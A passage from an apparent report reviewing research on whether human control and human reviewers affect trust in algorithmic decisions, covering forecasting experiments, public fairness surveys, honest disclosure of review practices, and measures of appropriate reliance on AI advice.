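Another online experiment, with 818 people, comes closer to showing an effect on trust. In a first round of ten forecasts, half the participants had to accept the model's forecasts. The rest could adjust them, either by up to 10 percentiles or without limit. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the forecasting process, though not significantly more confident that it had performed well. Everyone then learned how far off the forecasts had been. Satisfaction and confidence fell significantly only among people who couldn't adjust the forecasts,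 even though their forecasts had been slightly more accurate, if anything. For a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to let the model decide everything, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

By the end, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts from the start had more confidence in the model than in themselves, while the others had more confidence in themselves. This suggests that control raised trust, though practice may also have contributed. People with control in the first round had already tried to improve ten forecasts, while the others had only looked at them. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that this experience may have taught people how hard the task is. Someone who has hardly tried it could easily expect to do better than a model that misses by 17.5 percentiles.

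### When the alternative is another person

Strictly speaking, algorithm aversion involves comparing an algorithm's advice with another person's. Dietvorst's participants instead chose between an algorithm and their own judgment, which people tend to prefer to anyone's advice. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) removed self-confidence from the choice by offering advice from two outside sources.

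Sele and Chugunova gave 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, the same task of predicting American students' test results. Before each of four blocks of five students, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another participant. They selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles, and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. In one group, the estimate automatically became the participant's answer. The other group could change it as much as they liked before submitting.

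Participants who had to accept the estimate chose the algorithm 66% of the time, compared with 73% for those who could change it. So most people preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate person even when they had no control over the answer. Schaap, a researcher quoted in AIhub's *benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), says people choose whichever decision-maker, human or machine, offers them the most benefit or the most control.

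The gain of 7 points is far smaller than Dietvorst's, probably in large part because the alternatives differed. Dietvorst's participants could keep full control by turning the model down. Zurich participants who turned the algorithm down got another person's estimate instead, and had the same control over it as they would have had over the algorithm's. Much of the apparent aversion to algorithms in the earlier experiments may therefore have been reluctance to hand the decision to anyone else. The Zurich participants also viewed technology favourably, and two-thirds already chose the algorithm, which left less room for an increase.

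Participants who could make changes were also more confident in the predictions they submitted, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't. But their predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

The errors came from changing the wrong estimates. Participants changed 63% of the estimates they could change. They changed the worst quarter, those off by at least 26 percentiles, slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by less when they did (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). This is not very surprising, since they had the same nine facts as the model and never found out which estimates had been wrong. If a student did far better than those facts suggested, both the model's estimate and the participant's would be too low.

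People may do better when they have information the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts improved accuracy, but their small ones did not.

The two sets of experiments compare control with different alternatives, which is why they seem to disagree about whether it helps accuracy. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who refused the model used their own forecasts, which were much worse. In the second round of the two-stage experiment, for example, people who relied on themselves were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who left everything to the model by 18.2. Letting people adjust the model persuaded more of them to use it, and that improved accuracy more than their adjustments reduced it. Sele and Chugunova's participants received an equally good estimate whichever source they chose,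 so their adjustments reduced accuracy with no offsetting gain.

Participants still supported oversight. They were asked how far a human should stay in the loop when algorithms make important decisions about people, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75.3, and over 30% answered 100. Sele and Chugunova suggest that people either don't know that intervention can reduce accuracy or accept the loss to keep a person involved.

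### Explaining the model or helping to build it

*Outcome control* is the ability to change a system's result. Designers can also offer users other things, such as an explanation of how the system works. If people want to change forecasts because they can't see how the system produces them, an explanation might serve just as well.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this by asking 280 people online to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. Participants knew the time, the type of day, the weather, that demand averaged 190 bikes and that the model was off by about 80. Some could accept or refuse the model but not change it, some could also shift each of its forecasts by up to 50 bikes, and some could use it freely. About half of each group saw graphs of how each factor pushed the forecast up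 or down.

The option to adjust had much the same effect as Dietvorst had found: 73.9% of people chose the model when they had the option, compared with 51.1% when they didn't. Seeing the graphs made little difference. Of the people who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of adjustment on accuracy also didn't depend on whether people had seen the graphs.

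Adjustment again improved accuracy mainly by getting people to use the model. The average error was 128 bikes for people who couldn't change its forecasts, 110 for those with the 50-bike limit and 100 for those who could change them freely. Even the last group's average error was higher than the model's usual error of about 80. But 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, so some people improved on those predictions.

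The experiment is a fairly weak test of explanations. Participants saw the graphs once, before they knew they would have to choose, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Explaining each forecast might have worked better. The researchers measured choices and errors but did not ask for trust ratings, so the graphs could have raised trust undetected.

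Users can also have a say in how a system reaches its results, which is *process control*. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, define it as letting users decide which inputs and which type of algorithm go into training a model. For a model that predicts test results, a user might remove family background from the inputs, or pick one statistical method over another. (A user who edits an AI agent's plan has process control of a different kind, over a single task.)

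Their experiments, which also ran online, only partly reproduced the benefit of outcome control. Bohlen and colleagues found the benefit clearly, so it is probably real but sensitive to details of the task. Process control made people more willing to use the model when they could choose the training algorithm, but not when they could change the inputs. People who had both process and outcome control were no more willing than people who had just one of them.

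Choosing the training algorithm mattered more to users than choosing the inputs, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they valued process control because it let them apply what they know. An ordinary person can have a sensible opinion about whether a student's friends affect a test result, but few people have the technical knowledge to choose between training algorithms. Combining the two kinds of control brought no extra benefit, which fits Dietvorst's finding that a limit of 2 percentiles attracted about as many people as a limit of 10. A little control seems to increase people's willingness to use a system almost as much as greater control does.

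### When correcting a system lowers trust

Dietvorst's participants could leave a forecast alone if they were happy with it. Many systems require users to do more, such as correct every mistake so that the system can learn. Studies of human teams suggest that correcting a system might build trust, because they found that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their suggestions. But they also found that trust falls if the leader ignores those suggestions.

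*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) looked for the same pattern with software. In an online study, 153 people saw 90 pictures in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. In 18 of the pictures, it had missed a face or put a box around something else. One group fixed each mistake by deleting or drawing boxes, and believed the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each picture as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

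The system wasn't actually learning. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and decided in advance whether accuracy would rise from 70% to 90% over three rounds, fall from 90% to 70%, or stay at 80%. This let them separate the effect of giving corrections from the effect of using a better system.

People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. The trust score was their average agreement with three statements, such as that the system "performs reliably". Correcting the boxes had a modest effect, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust scores. The effect was about the same whether the system appeared to get better or worse, so trust did not follow the pattern from human teams. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors they have worked on, but quickly pass over correct answers and forget them. Participants may also have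 resented the extra work.

The group that corrected boxes did more work than the other group and also believed that the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these two differences. They kept the data from two of the earlier groups and added two new groups, for a total of 107 people. Some people drew boxes and others only judged right or wrong, and in each case some believed that the system was learning and some did not. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

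This time, correcting boxes did not significantly affect rated trust or lower estimates of the system's accuracy, although the accuracy result was right at the usual threshold for significance. The only clear difference was that people who corrected boxes were more inclined to think the system had got worse over the three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues still write in their abstract that correcting a system lowers trust when there is an objectively right answer, but that claim is based on the 2020 ratings.

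In two more experiments, first 144 people online and then 94 computing students read textbook passages that a system had labelled as history or computer science. The system also listed the five words that had most influenced its choice. Some participants gave no feedback, some only corrected the label, and some also listed words of their own. Trust ratings were about the same in every group. Participants in every group came to think that the system was becoming more accurate, although it wasn't.

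Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how subjective the feedback is. A box either contains a face or doesn't, so correcting it feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. Choosing the five words that best mark a passage as history is partly a matter of opinion, and may feel more like teaching the system to think as you do. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they didn't compare subjective and objective versions of the same task. The text system also gave reasons for its answers while the face system did not, and that alone could have affected trust. The contrast is also based on only one experiment that found lower trust and three smaller ones that found no significant difference.

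Honeycutt's and Dietvorst's experiments also differed in ways that may matter more than subjectivity. Honeycutt's participants had to give feedback on every item and earned nothing for drawing a box well. Dietvorst's participants could choose whether to change a forecast, and a better forecast could earn them money. Users may react quite differently to correcting a system when it is required than when it is optional.

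### Why a little control is enough to change people's choices

People may value control for more than *error correction*, the ability to fix answers they think are wrong. Letting participants adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 47% to 68%, though even perfect use of the option would typically have gained them nothing. Moving every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would cut the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5. The bonus in that experiment was 50 cents for an average error of up to 5 percentiles and fell by 10 cents for each further 5, so both errors would earn 20 cents. Participants may have overestimated what their corrections could do, as the Zurich participants seem to have done.

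Another explanation is *ownership*. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that people who adjust a forecast may come to feel that the final answer is theirs. We tend to be more forgiving of our own mistakes, which would explain why disappointing results put off only those of Dietvorst's participants who'd had no say. It would also explain why people in Zurich were more confident in predictions they had been free to change, whatever the source. But none of these researchers asked participants whether the answer felt like their own. And although unlimited freedom to adjust ought to create a stronger sense of ownership, it left Dietvorst's participants no more satisfied than the 10-percentile limit did.

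It is also possible that *felt control* is enough, and that people simply like having a say, however little it changes. A placebo control, which does nothing although the user believes it works, is the cleanest way to test this. Honeycutt's system was a placebo, since it only appeared to learn. In the 2026 experiment with faces, people who were told that the system was learning from them were mildly convinced, giving an average rating of 4.7 out of 7 to the statement that it used their feedback correctly. They trusted it no more than people who believed that it wasn't learning. In 2020, participants who saw accuracy rise were more convinced that the system had used their corrections than those who saw no change, but they did not trust it significantly more.

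Believing that they influence a system therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people trust it more, at least when they are correcting obvious mistakes. It is still unclear whether this belief is enough to make people use a system, because Honeycutt and colleagues' participants couldn't refuse. Dietvorst's 2-percentile limit on changes comes close to a placebo, but the changes were real and people knew how small they were. A direct test would let some people appear to adjust a forecast while the computer secretly submitted the original, and compare their choices with those of people who could really adjust it or couldn't adjust it at all.

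Even without that test, the design that worked best for Dietvorst and colleagues is a poor model for oversight. They wanted people to rely on a forecast that was usually better than their own, and a tight limit on changes kept people close to it. The same limit would stop a reviewer from correcting a serious mistake. A benefits caseworker who could move a risk score by only two points might be happier to use the software but could not restore a payment it had wrongly stopped.

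## Does a human reviewer reassure the people affected by a decision?

The cleaner whose benefit the software wrongly stopped cannot adjust or override its output, and only receives a letter, which may mention that a caseworker made the final decision. Researchers have mostly studied the effect of being told this by describing a decision to members of the public and asking how fair it seems or how much they trust it. People usually prefer a human to make the final decision, though how strongly depends on the setting and on what they think of the human. They can prefer this even when the human doesn't improve the decision.

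### How fair a decision seems

For *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) surveyed a random sample of the German population in July 2021. Each of 3,930 people rated the fairness of four hypothetical decisions: a bank offering someone special products or restricting their credit, an employer hiring or dismissing someone, a prison considering early release, and a job centre granting support or cutting benefits.

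The descriptions varied at random in who made the decision. In the automated version, a computer program compared the person's data with other people's and decided by itself. In the combined version, the program made the same comparison and gave a recommendation to an employee, who decided. In the mainly human version, the employee made both the comparison and the decision, using information from the program. In some descriptions, the program also used whatever it could find about the person on the internet.

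Respondents rated the combined version about as fair as the mainly human one, and both as fairer than the automated one, on a four-point scale from "not at all fair" to "very fair". Kern and colleagues also asked how acceptable each decision was, and the answers correlated strongly with the fairness ratings (0.91). Respondents therefore did not object to software making recommendations, as long as an employee made the decision.

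Removing the employee lowered fairness ratings most in hiring and prisons, the two settings respondents already considered least fair. In banking, respondents rated the combined version as fairer than the mainly human one. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may see lending as easier to standardise than hiring, or may worry more when a decision has serious consequences, but the researchers did not measure how serious each decision seemed to respondents.

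A human decision-maker improved the ratings, but most ratings across the experiment were still "not at all fair" or "a little fair". Respondents also differed greatly in their general attitude, so someone who disliked one of the four descriptions tended to dislike the others. Kern and colleagues deliberately gave respondents no role in the story. A job seeker who has just lost money might care less about who decided and more about getting it back.

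Combined decisions don't always rate as well as human ones. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about plain-language summaries of clinical trials, found that patients trusted summaries written by AI alone the least and those written by humans alone the most.

### One sentence of assurance

Kern's descriptions changed the decision process itself. The public policy researcher Aoki tested a smaller change in an experiment published in 2021, about an AI system that would help prepare nursing care plans in Japan. Aoki assured some respondents, but not others, that a human remained in the decision loop.

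*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024), which reviews research on trust in public-sector AI, reports that the assurance increased the share of respondents who trusted an AI-assisted care plan more than one prepared without AI. Aoki also tested whether stating the purposes of using AI helped, and found no strong evidence that it did. In Aoki's earlier experiment on government chatbots, stating purposes that directly benefited citizens, such as faster and more uniform answers, increased trust only slightly.

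Respondents could not check the assurance. A care provider could truthfully give it whether an experienced nurse rewrote half the plans or a clerk approved all of them unread. The experiment therefore shows that people value having a human in the loop, but not that they can tell whether that person's review is useful.

### Judges and police officers

We might expect the preference for humans to be strongest in court. In two experiments, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, 2022) asked 1,822 Americans to imagine that they and their partner had agreed to divorce. Either an experienced local judge or a fully automated AI system would handle the case.

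| Average rating in the second experiment (1,214 people) | Human judge | Algorithmic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the judge (1 to 9) | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Willingness to submit the case (1 to 11) | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| Expected speed (1 to 9) | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Expected cost (1 to 9) | 5.5 | 4.3 |

Participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper than a human judge but were still much less willing to use it. Relative to the variation in people's answers, the gap in willingness was about twice the gap in trust. People trusted the algorithm even less if the case involved an emotional complication, such as a partner's mental health problems. Technical complications, such as a mortgage and unequal shares of property, did not reduce trust in the algorithm, but in the second experiment they reduced trust in the human judge.

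Courts are more likely to introduce AI that helps a judge, an arrangement Yalcin and colleagues did not test. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, asked 1,800 Americans to read about judges who used varying amounts of AI help to decide on bail or a sentence. Participants generally saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate. A judge made every decision, so keeping a human in charge did not fully make up for the use of AI.

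Black participants considered the AI-assisted decisions fairer, and trusted them more, than white and Hispanic participants did. Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of Black adults said that the courts and police treat Black people less fairly than white people. If people expect a judge to be biased, promising them that a judge will make the final decision isn't very reassuring.

A British experiment on policing supports the same conclusion. In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) gave each of 642 people one of two stories. In one, a sergeant decided whether to stop and search some men who looked suspicious. In the other, an inspector decided whether to send extra officers to a high-crime area. The officer relied either on experience or on a new algorithm, and the action either succeeded or failed.

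For the decision about an area, people trusted the officer's experience far more than the algorithm, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. For the stop and search, they trusted the two equally and, if anything, considered the algorithm slightly fairer. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial bias in stop and search, and so may be more open to involving a machine. The researchers didn't ask participants about this, and the two stories also differed in how many people the decision affected.

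An officer took the action in every story in Hobson and colleagues' experiment, although they describe it as a comparison of decisions by officers and by algorithms. People were therefore reacting to an official's use of an algorithm, as in the American study of judges. Across both stories, whether the action succeeded or failed affected trust about one and a half times as much as whether the officer relied on experience or an algorithm. People affected by a decision usually know how their own case turned out, so a reviewer's presence may do little to reassure those whose case went badly, even if it reassures the others.

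People also do not always rank human judgment above a machine's. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe experiments by Kennedy and colleagues in which participants gave more weight to an algorithm's forecasts of political events and reoffending than to those of human experts. Participants gave an expert's forecast more weight if the expert had seen the algorithm's advice. Even so, they seemed to want a trained person involved somewhere.

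### A banker in the loop

All of these participants were responding to stories. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks to test how real customers responded when they could earn money. The study ran at two branches in 2021 and concerned investments in personal loans, a product the bank was considering.

The researchers first trained an AI system to predict which borrowers would default. They then asked 27 of the bank's advisers to assess loans and give a first answer, then look at the AI's risk ratings and give a final recommendation. The advisers' final recommendations differed from the AI's about 30% of the time but were not more accurate. Their accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference small enough to be chance.

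Next, the researchers recruited customers visiting the branches and included 130 of them in the analysis. Each customer looked at the same ten loans, with €100 to invest or keep for each one. Some customers would receive the actual proceeds of one decision. All of them decided once without advice and once with it. One group learned that the advice came from an AI system, and another that it came from a banker working with AI. A third group got the banker's AI-assisted advice but was told only about the banker.

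For four of the loans, the AI and the bankers had given identical advice. Customers followed it 79% of the time if they believed a banker had been involved and 68% if they believed it came from AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of the banker at 15.5 percentage points. The effect was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 points for the safer ones, where it was not statistically significant.

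Yang and colleagues argue that the banker provides *emotional trust*, a feeling of comfort and reassurance that is separate from any belief that the advice is better. Customers followed a banker and an AI system together no more than they followed a banker alone, which suggests they did not expect the two to catch each other's mistakes. People need emotional trust most when they are unsure, which would explain the larger effect for risky loans.

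They tested this in an online experiment with 87 people. This time everyone saw the same advice and was told it was right about 70% of the time, whichever adviser they had. People still followed it more often when a banker was involved (71% against 65%). Among those who had been unsure of their own decisions, the banker's involvement was associated with greater emotional trust, which in turn was associated with following the advice. Before hearing how accurate the advice was, participants had expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time, so they did not have an especially high opinion of bankers' forecasting.

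The evidence is stronger for the effect than for the explanation. Participants answered the questions about trust after making their decisions, so some may have felt warmly towards an adviser because they had just followed the advice. Answers to the questions meant to measure belief in the adviser's competence were also inconsistent with one another, which makes it hard to rule out that belief as an explanation.

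Customers in the bank study benefited from relying more on the advice. Yang and colleagues estimate that those who heard about the banker earned about 45% more from their final decisions than those who heard only about the AI. Both sets of advice were right for seven of the ten loans, so following them was generally sensible. But the banker would have reassured customers just as much if the advice had been right for only three, and Yang and colleagues warn that a human in the loop can encourage over-reliance when the advice is poor.

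### What people infer from a reviewer

Comfort is probably only part of a human reviewer's appeal. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, lists several assumptions people make when they hear that a human is involved. The most obvious is *competence*, the belief that the reviewer will catch errors. This belief depends on who the reviewer is. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) finds that people's views of whether automated decisions are helpful and fair depend more on confidence in the clinician who uses the technology than on trust in the technology. Kern and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw automated decisions as more legitimate if a "privacy professional" oversaw them, even compared with purely human decisions.

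Human involvement can reassure people even when no human takes part in the decision itself. In *In AI We Trust?* (2019), participants trusted an AI system's decision more if people, rather than an automated method, had trained the system. When a human made the decision, the training method made no difference. One participant was happy to assume that the data scientists knew what they were doing, while another objected that the data scientists could have trained the system to be unfair without anyone outside knowing.

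People also expect a human to be fair in ways that software is not, by noticing what is unusual about their case and caring what happens to them. This fits Yalcin's divorce cases, where emotional details lowered trust in the algorithm but technical ones did not. It also fits *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), in which respondents gave AI's lack of empathy and accountability as reasons for trusting it less. Hobson and colleagues add that people can credit an officer with good motives. People cannot see the reasoning of either an officer or an algorithm, but they may give the officer the benefit of the doubt.

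A reviewer also looks like someone who can be held responsible for the result. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* describes experiments in which people blamed judges more for a mistaken sentence if the judges had used AI advice. The public apparently expects judges to think for themselves even when they have such advice.

People tend to believe that a human reviewer gives them a chance to be heard and perhaps to change the reviewer's mind. Decades of research on *procedural justice*, the fairness of how authorities reach decisions, support the importance of being heard. Fine and colleagues list having a voice and being able to get wrong decisions corrected among the main requirements of procedural justice. People who consider a procedure fair are more likely to accept a result they dislike.

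### Being reviewed and being heard

A reviewer who checks a file before the decision goes out gives the affected person no voice. The caseworker never speaks to the cleaner. The cleaner's first chance to mention the late wages comes after the payment has stopped, and whether that helps depends on who reads the objection and what that person has the power to do. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that most research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system and less often examines whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision.

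The right to contest can also improve accuracy, because it brings in information that neither the software nor the caseworker had. To use it, the cleaner needs to know what to contest. Ji discusses *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what would have changed their result. A letter explaining that the payment would have continued without last month's large deposit would point the cleaner to the payslips, while a letter saying only that a caseworker had reviewed the claim would not.

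Some evidence suggests that people notice whether they could object to a decision. *From institutional trust to AI adoption*, a study of Chinese public services, finds that trust in an AI service is less likely to make people willing to use it when they can't easily see how to get a decision reviewed or appealed. It recommends making human review, responsibility and appeal channels visible to citizens. But an agency could easily make these visible without making them effective, and a survey of willingness to use a service can't show whether the appeals work.

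### Trust that oversight has not earned

The main objection to advertising human oversight is that if people infer all these things from the mere mention of a reviewer, an organisation can win their trust without providing any of them. In-Mind describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatment, one automatically and the other with doctors reviewing its plans. Even if the second hospital's doctors change nothing, can't explain the tool's diagnoses and have no authority to overrule it, patients may prefer that hospital and accept the same mistakes with more confidence.

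The objection holds even if people are being sensible. Patients can't test a diagnostic system themselves, so they rely on the doctor's judgment instead of their own. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that such intermediaries can help laypeople place their trust well if the intermediaries themselves deserve trust. Affected people therefore need to know how often reviewers catch mistakes, but they can rarely find out. Ben Green's worry that oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable also applies to how patients and claimants see them.

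A defender of oversight can reply that reviewers do more than improve accuracy. Even if the doctors in the second hospital never improve on the tool's plans, they might still explain a plan to a frightened patient, listen to an objection and answer to a court or a medical regulator if something goes wrong. In-Mind, despite its scepticism, criticises the AI Act for concentrating on reducing risk and neglecting these other roles.

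This reply seems right, but only for reviewers who can actually do those things. It doesn't apply to a doctor who can't explain the diagnosis, or to a caseworker who can't offer a hearing because they aren't allowed to reopen the file. Whoever had the power to prevent the harm must also be held accountable. An organisation therefore has a good reason to employ a reviewer who meets these conditions, even if they add no accuracy, but this doesn't justify letting people believe that the reviewer makes the decision more accurate.

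### What an honest statement would disclose

The statement "A human reviews every decision" can be literally true and still mislead nearly everyone who reads it. A statement is honest only if what readers will naturally infer from it is also true. The table shows how this applies to the benefits office.

| What a claimant may infer | What would make it true | What the office should disclose |
|---|---|---|
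| Somebody checked for mistakes | The reviewer has enough time and information, and makes changes that are usually right | How long a review takes, how often it changes the result and how often the change proves correct |
| Somebody considered my circumstances | The reviewer reads things that the software ignores | Which documents the reviewer read, and whether the software's score came first |
| Somebody can explain this | The reviewer knows what drove the score | The main reasons for the score, or the fact that staff don't know them |
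| Somebody will answer for this | A person or body with power over the system faces consequences for errors | Who is responsible for the software and for the working conditions of its reviewers |
| I can change their mind | Someone with authority to reverse the decision will hear the objection | How to object, who decides, how long it takes and whether payments continue meanwhile |

The cleaner's letter would then have to say that software recommended stopping the payment because of a large deposit, and that a caseworker with about two minutes per file confirmed it. It would also have to say that the caseworker's manager expects agreement with the software at least 95% of the time. If the office is too embarrassed to send that letter, it should change how it reviews cases before it rewrites the letter.

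*Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* describes an experiment in which very detailed information about an AI system's inner workings sometimes confused people. The facts in the table are about the review and the appeal, which are easier to understand, but it would still make sense to put the reason for the decision and the way to object at the top of the letter.

Telling customers only how accurate the advice is would probably not be enough either. Yang's online participants were all told that their advice was right about 70% of the time, and those with a banker still followed it more often. Each participant saw only one version, so none of them learned that the figure was the same with or without the banker. An honest bank would also tell its customers when a banker makes no difference to accuracy.

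## Does having control make users' trust more accurate?

Dietvorst's participants used a model more when they could adjust its forecasts, and this helped them because the model was usually more accurate than they were. But when a system is right on some tasks and wrong on others, users need to trust it on the right ones. Control might help them do that, since people who handle a system's work have more chances to notice its mistakes. The most direct experiment on this question found no such benefit, but it used a measure of accurate trust that needs explaining because most studies don't use it.

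### Two users with the same acceptance rate

Suppose an AI system labels 100 expense claims as valid or invalid and gets 80 of them right. Two users, Anna and Ben, each accept 80 labels and reverse the other 20.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Share of errors rejected | 40% | 80% |
| Final decisions that are right | 76 | 92 |

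Anna and Ben could give identical answers on a trust questionnaire. Both also accept exactly as many labels as the system gets right, so their trust looks perfectly calibrated. But most of the labels Ben rejects are wrong, while most of the labels Anna rejects are right. Anna would have made more correct decisions by accepting every label, which would have given her 80. She still does better than chance, because accepting 80 labels at random would give her 68 correct decisions on average.

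*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) covers how the share of a system's labels that users accept relates to their accuracy in two-way decisions like these. With a system that is 80% accurate, users who accept 80% of its labels can be anywhere from 60% to 100% accurate. Users who accept fewer than 60% always do worse than the system alone, because even if every label they accept is right, they reverse too many others that were also right.

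Final accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose a system labels 100 cases and gets 70 right. A user who accepts only 30 labels, all of them right, also rejects all 30 errors and so makes 60 right decisions. A user who accepts 90 labels, including all 30 errors, also makes 60 right decisions. The first user needs a reason to accept more labels, while the second needs help finding mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates the losses from following an AI system too often or too rarely from the losses from failing to tell good advice from bad.

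Questionnaires are an even less direct measure of whether users' trust is accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted and would rely on an AI system followed its advice more often. But the correlation was 0.43, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Measuring what the advice changed

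Anna's 12 accepted errors could have arisen in two ways. She may have had the right answer and given it up, or she may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. To find out, researchers ask people to decide alone, show them the advice, and let them decide again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures for this set-up:

*Relative AI reliance* = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

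*Relative self-reliance* = cases in which the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each. Neither includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgment the person relied on.

Suppose that Anna, deciding alone, correctly judges 60 of the 80 claims that the system gets right and 10 of the 20 that it gets wrong. She then disagrees with the system 20 times when it is right and switches to its answer 8 times, so her relative AI reliance is 8/20, or 40%. She disagrees 10 times when it is wrong and keeps her own answer 8 times, so her relative self-reliance is 8/10, or 80%. She accepts 12 of the system's errors, but she had already made 10 of those mistakes herself and switched to the system's wrong answer only twice.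 Her bigger problem is that she rejects the system's correct answer 12 times.

That is useful for training Anna, but it doesn't help an employer who wants her to catch the system's errors, because the 10 shared mistakes still get through. For oversight, the overall share of system errors that users reject matters at least as much as relative self-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. The two figures show skill at telling good advice from bad only if they add up to clearly more than 100%, because people who kept their first answer 70% of the time, whatever the advice, would have scored 30% and 70%. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless take the 72%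 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, the figures were 39% and 69%, which is a little better.

In the same experiment, people who rated their trust in the AI higher had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they followed more of both its good and bad advice. The highlighted words changed how people relied on the system, but the average trust rating stayed almost the same (4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them).

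A change to a system can improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. A score that combines the two can hide this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2 to 4 percentage points. That score counts both accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice. But people overrode 40% of the wrong advice without explanations and 38% with them, so they were no better at catching errors.

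### What studies tend to confuse

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of the final decision, making it the most common measure. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, which would give Anna and Ben the same score. Eight counted how often people switched to the AI's answer, which treats a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one.

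Studies also define "over-reliance" differently. Ten of them use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts every accepted error as over-reliance, so Anna over-relies 12 times. Another ten use Schemmer's measures, under which she over-relies twice. Two studies could therefore report very different rates of over-reliance for people who behaved identically. Researchers also use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably.

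Another way to measure reliance is to compare people's skill with and without advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort pictures into two categories, first alone and then on another day with advice that supposedly came from an AI. They measured skill with *d′* ("d-prime"), a statistic from signal detection theory that is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the categories apart. The average was 0.95 without advice, 2.46 when the advice was right and 0.28 when it was wrong. Someone who relied on the advice perfectly would have improved when it was right and done no worse than without it when it was wrong.

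These participants accepted 86% of the right advice and 45% of the wrong advice. They were about as willing as Anna to take good advice and somewhat better at rejecting bad advice. Peters and Scharlau had told some of them to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This instruction made almost no difference to how often they accepted the AI's advice, and they gained slightly less than the others did when the advice was right.

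### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

People judge advice on pictures or hotel reviews one item at a time. An AI agent makes a plan and then acts on it, so a user could take control at either stage. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both. The researchers expected both kinds of control to make trust more accurate, because people who edited a plan would look at it critically, as programmers do when they debug code, and people who checked each action would discover the agent's mistakes.

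Their agent ran on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo and worked in a simulation, so it moved no real money and booked no real flights. Its six everyday tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. For each task, it wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action, such as creating an alarm.

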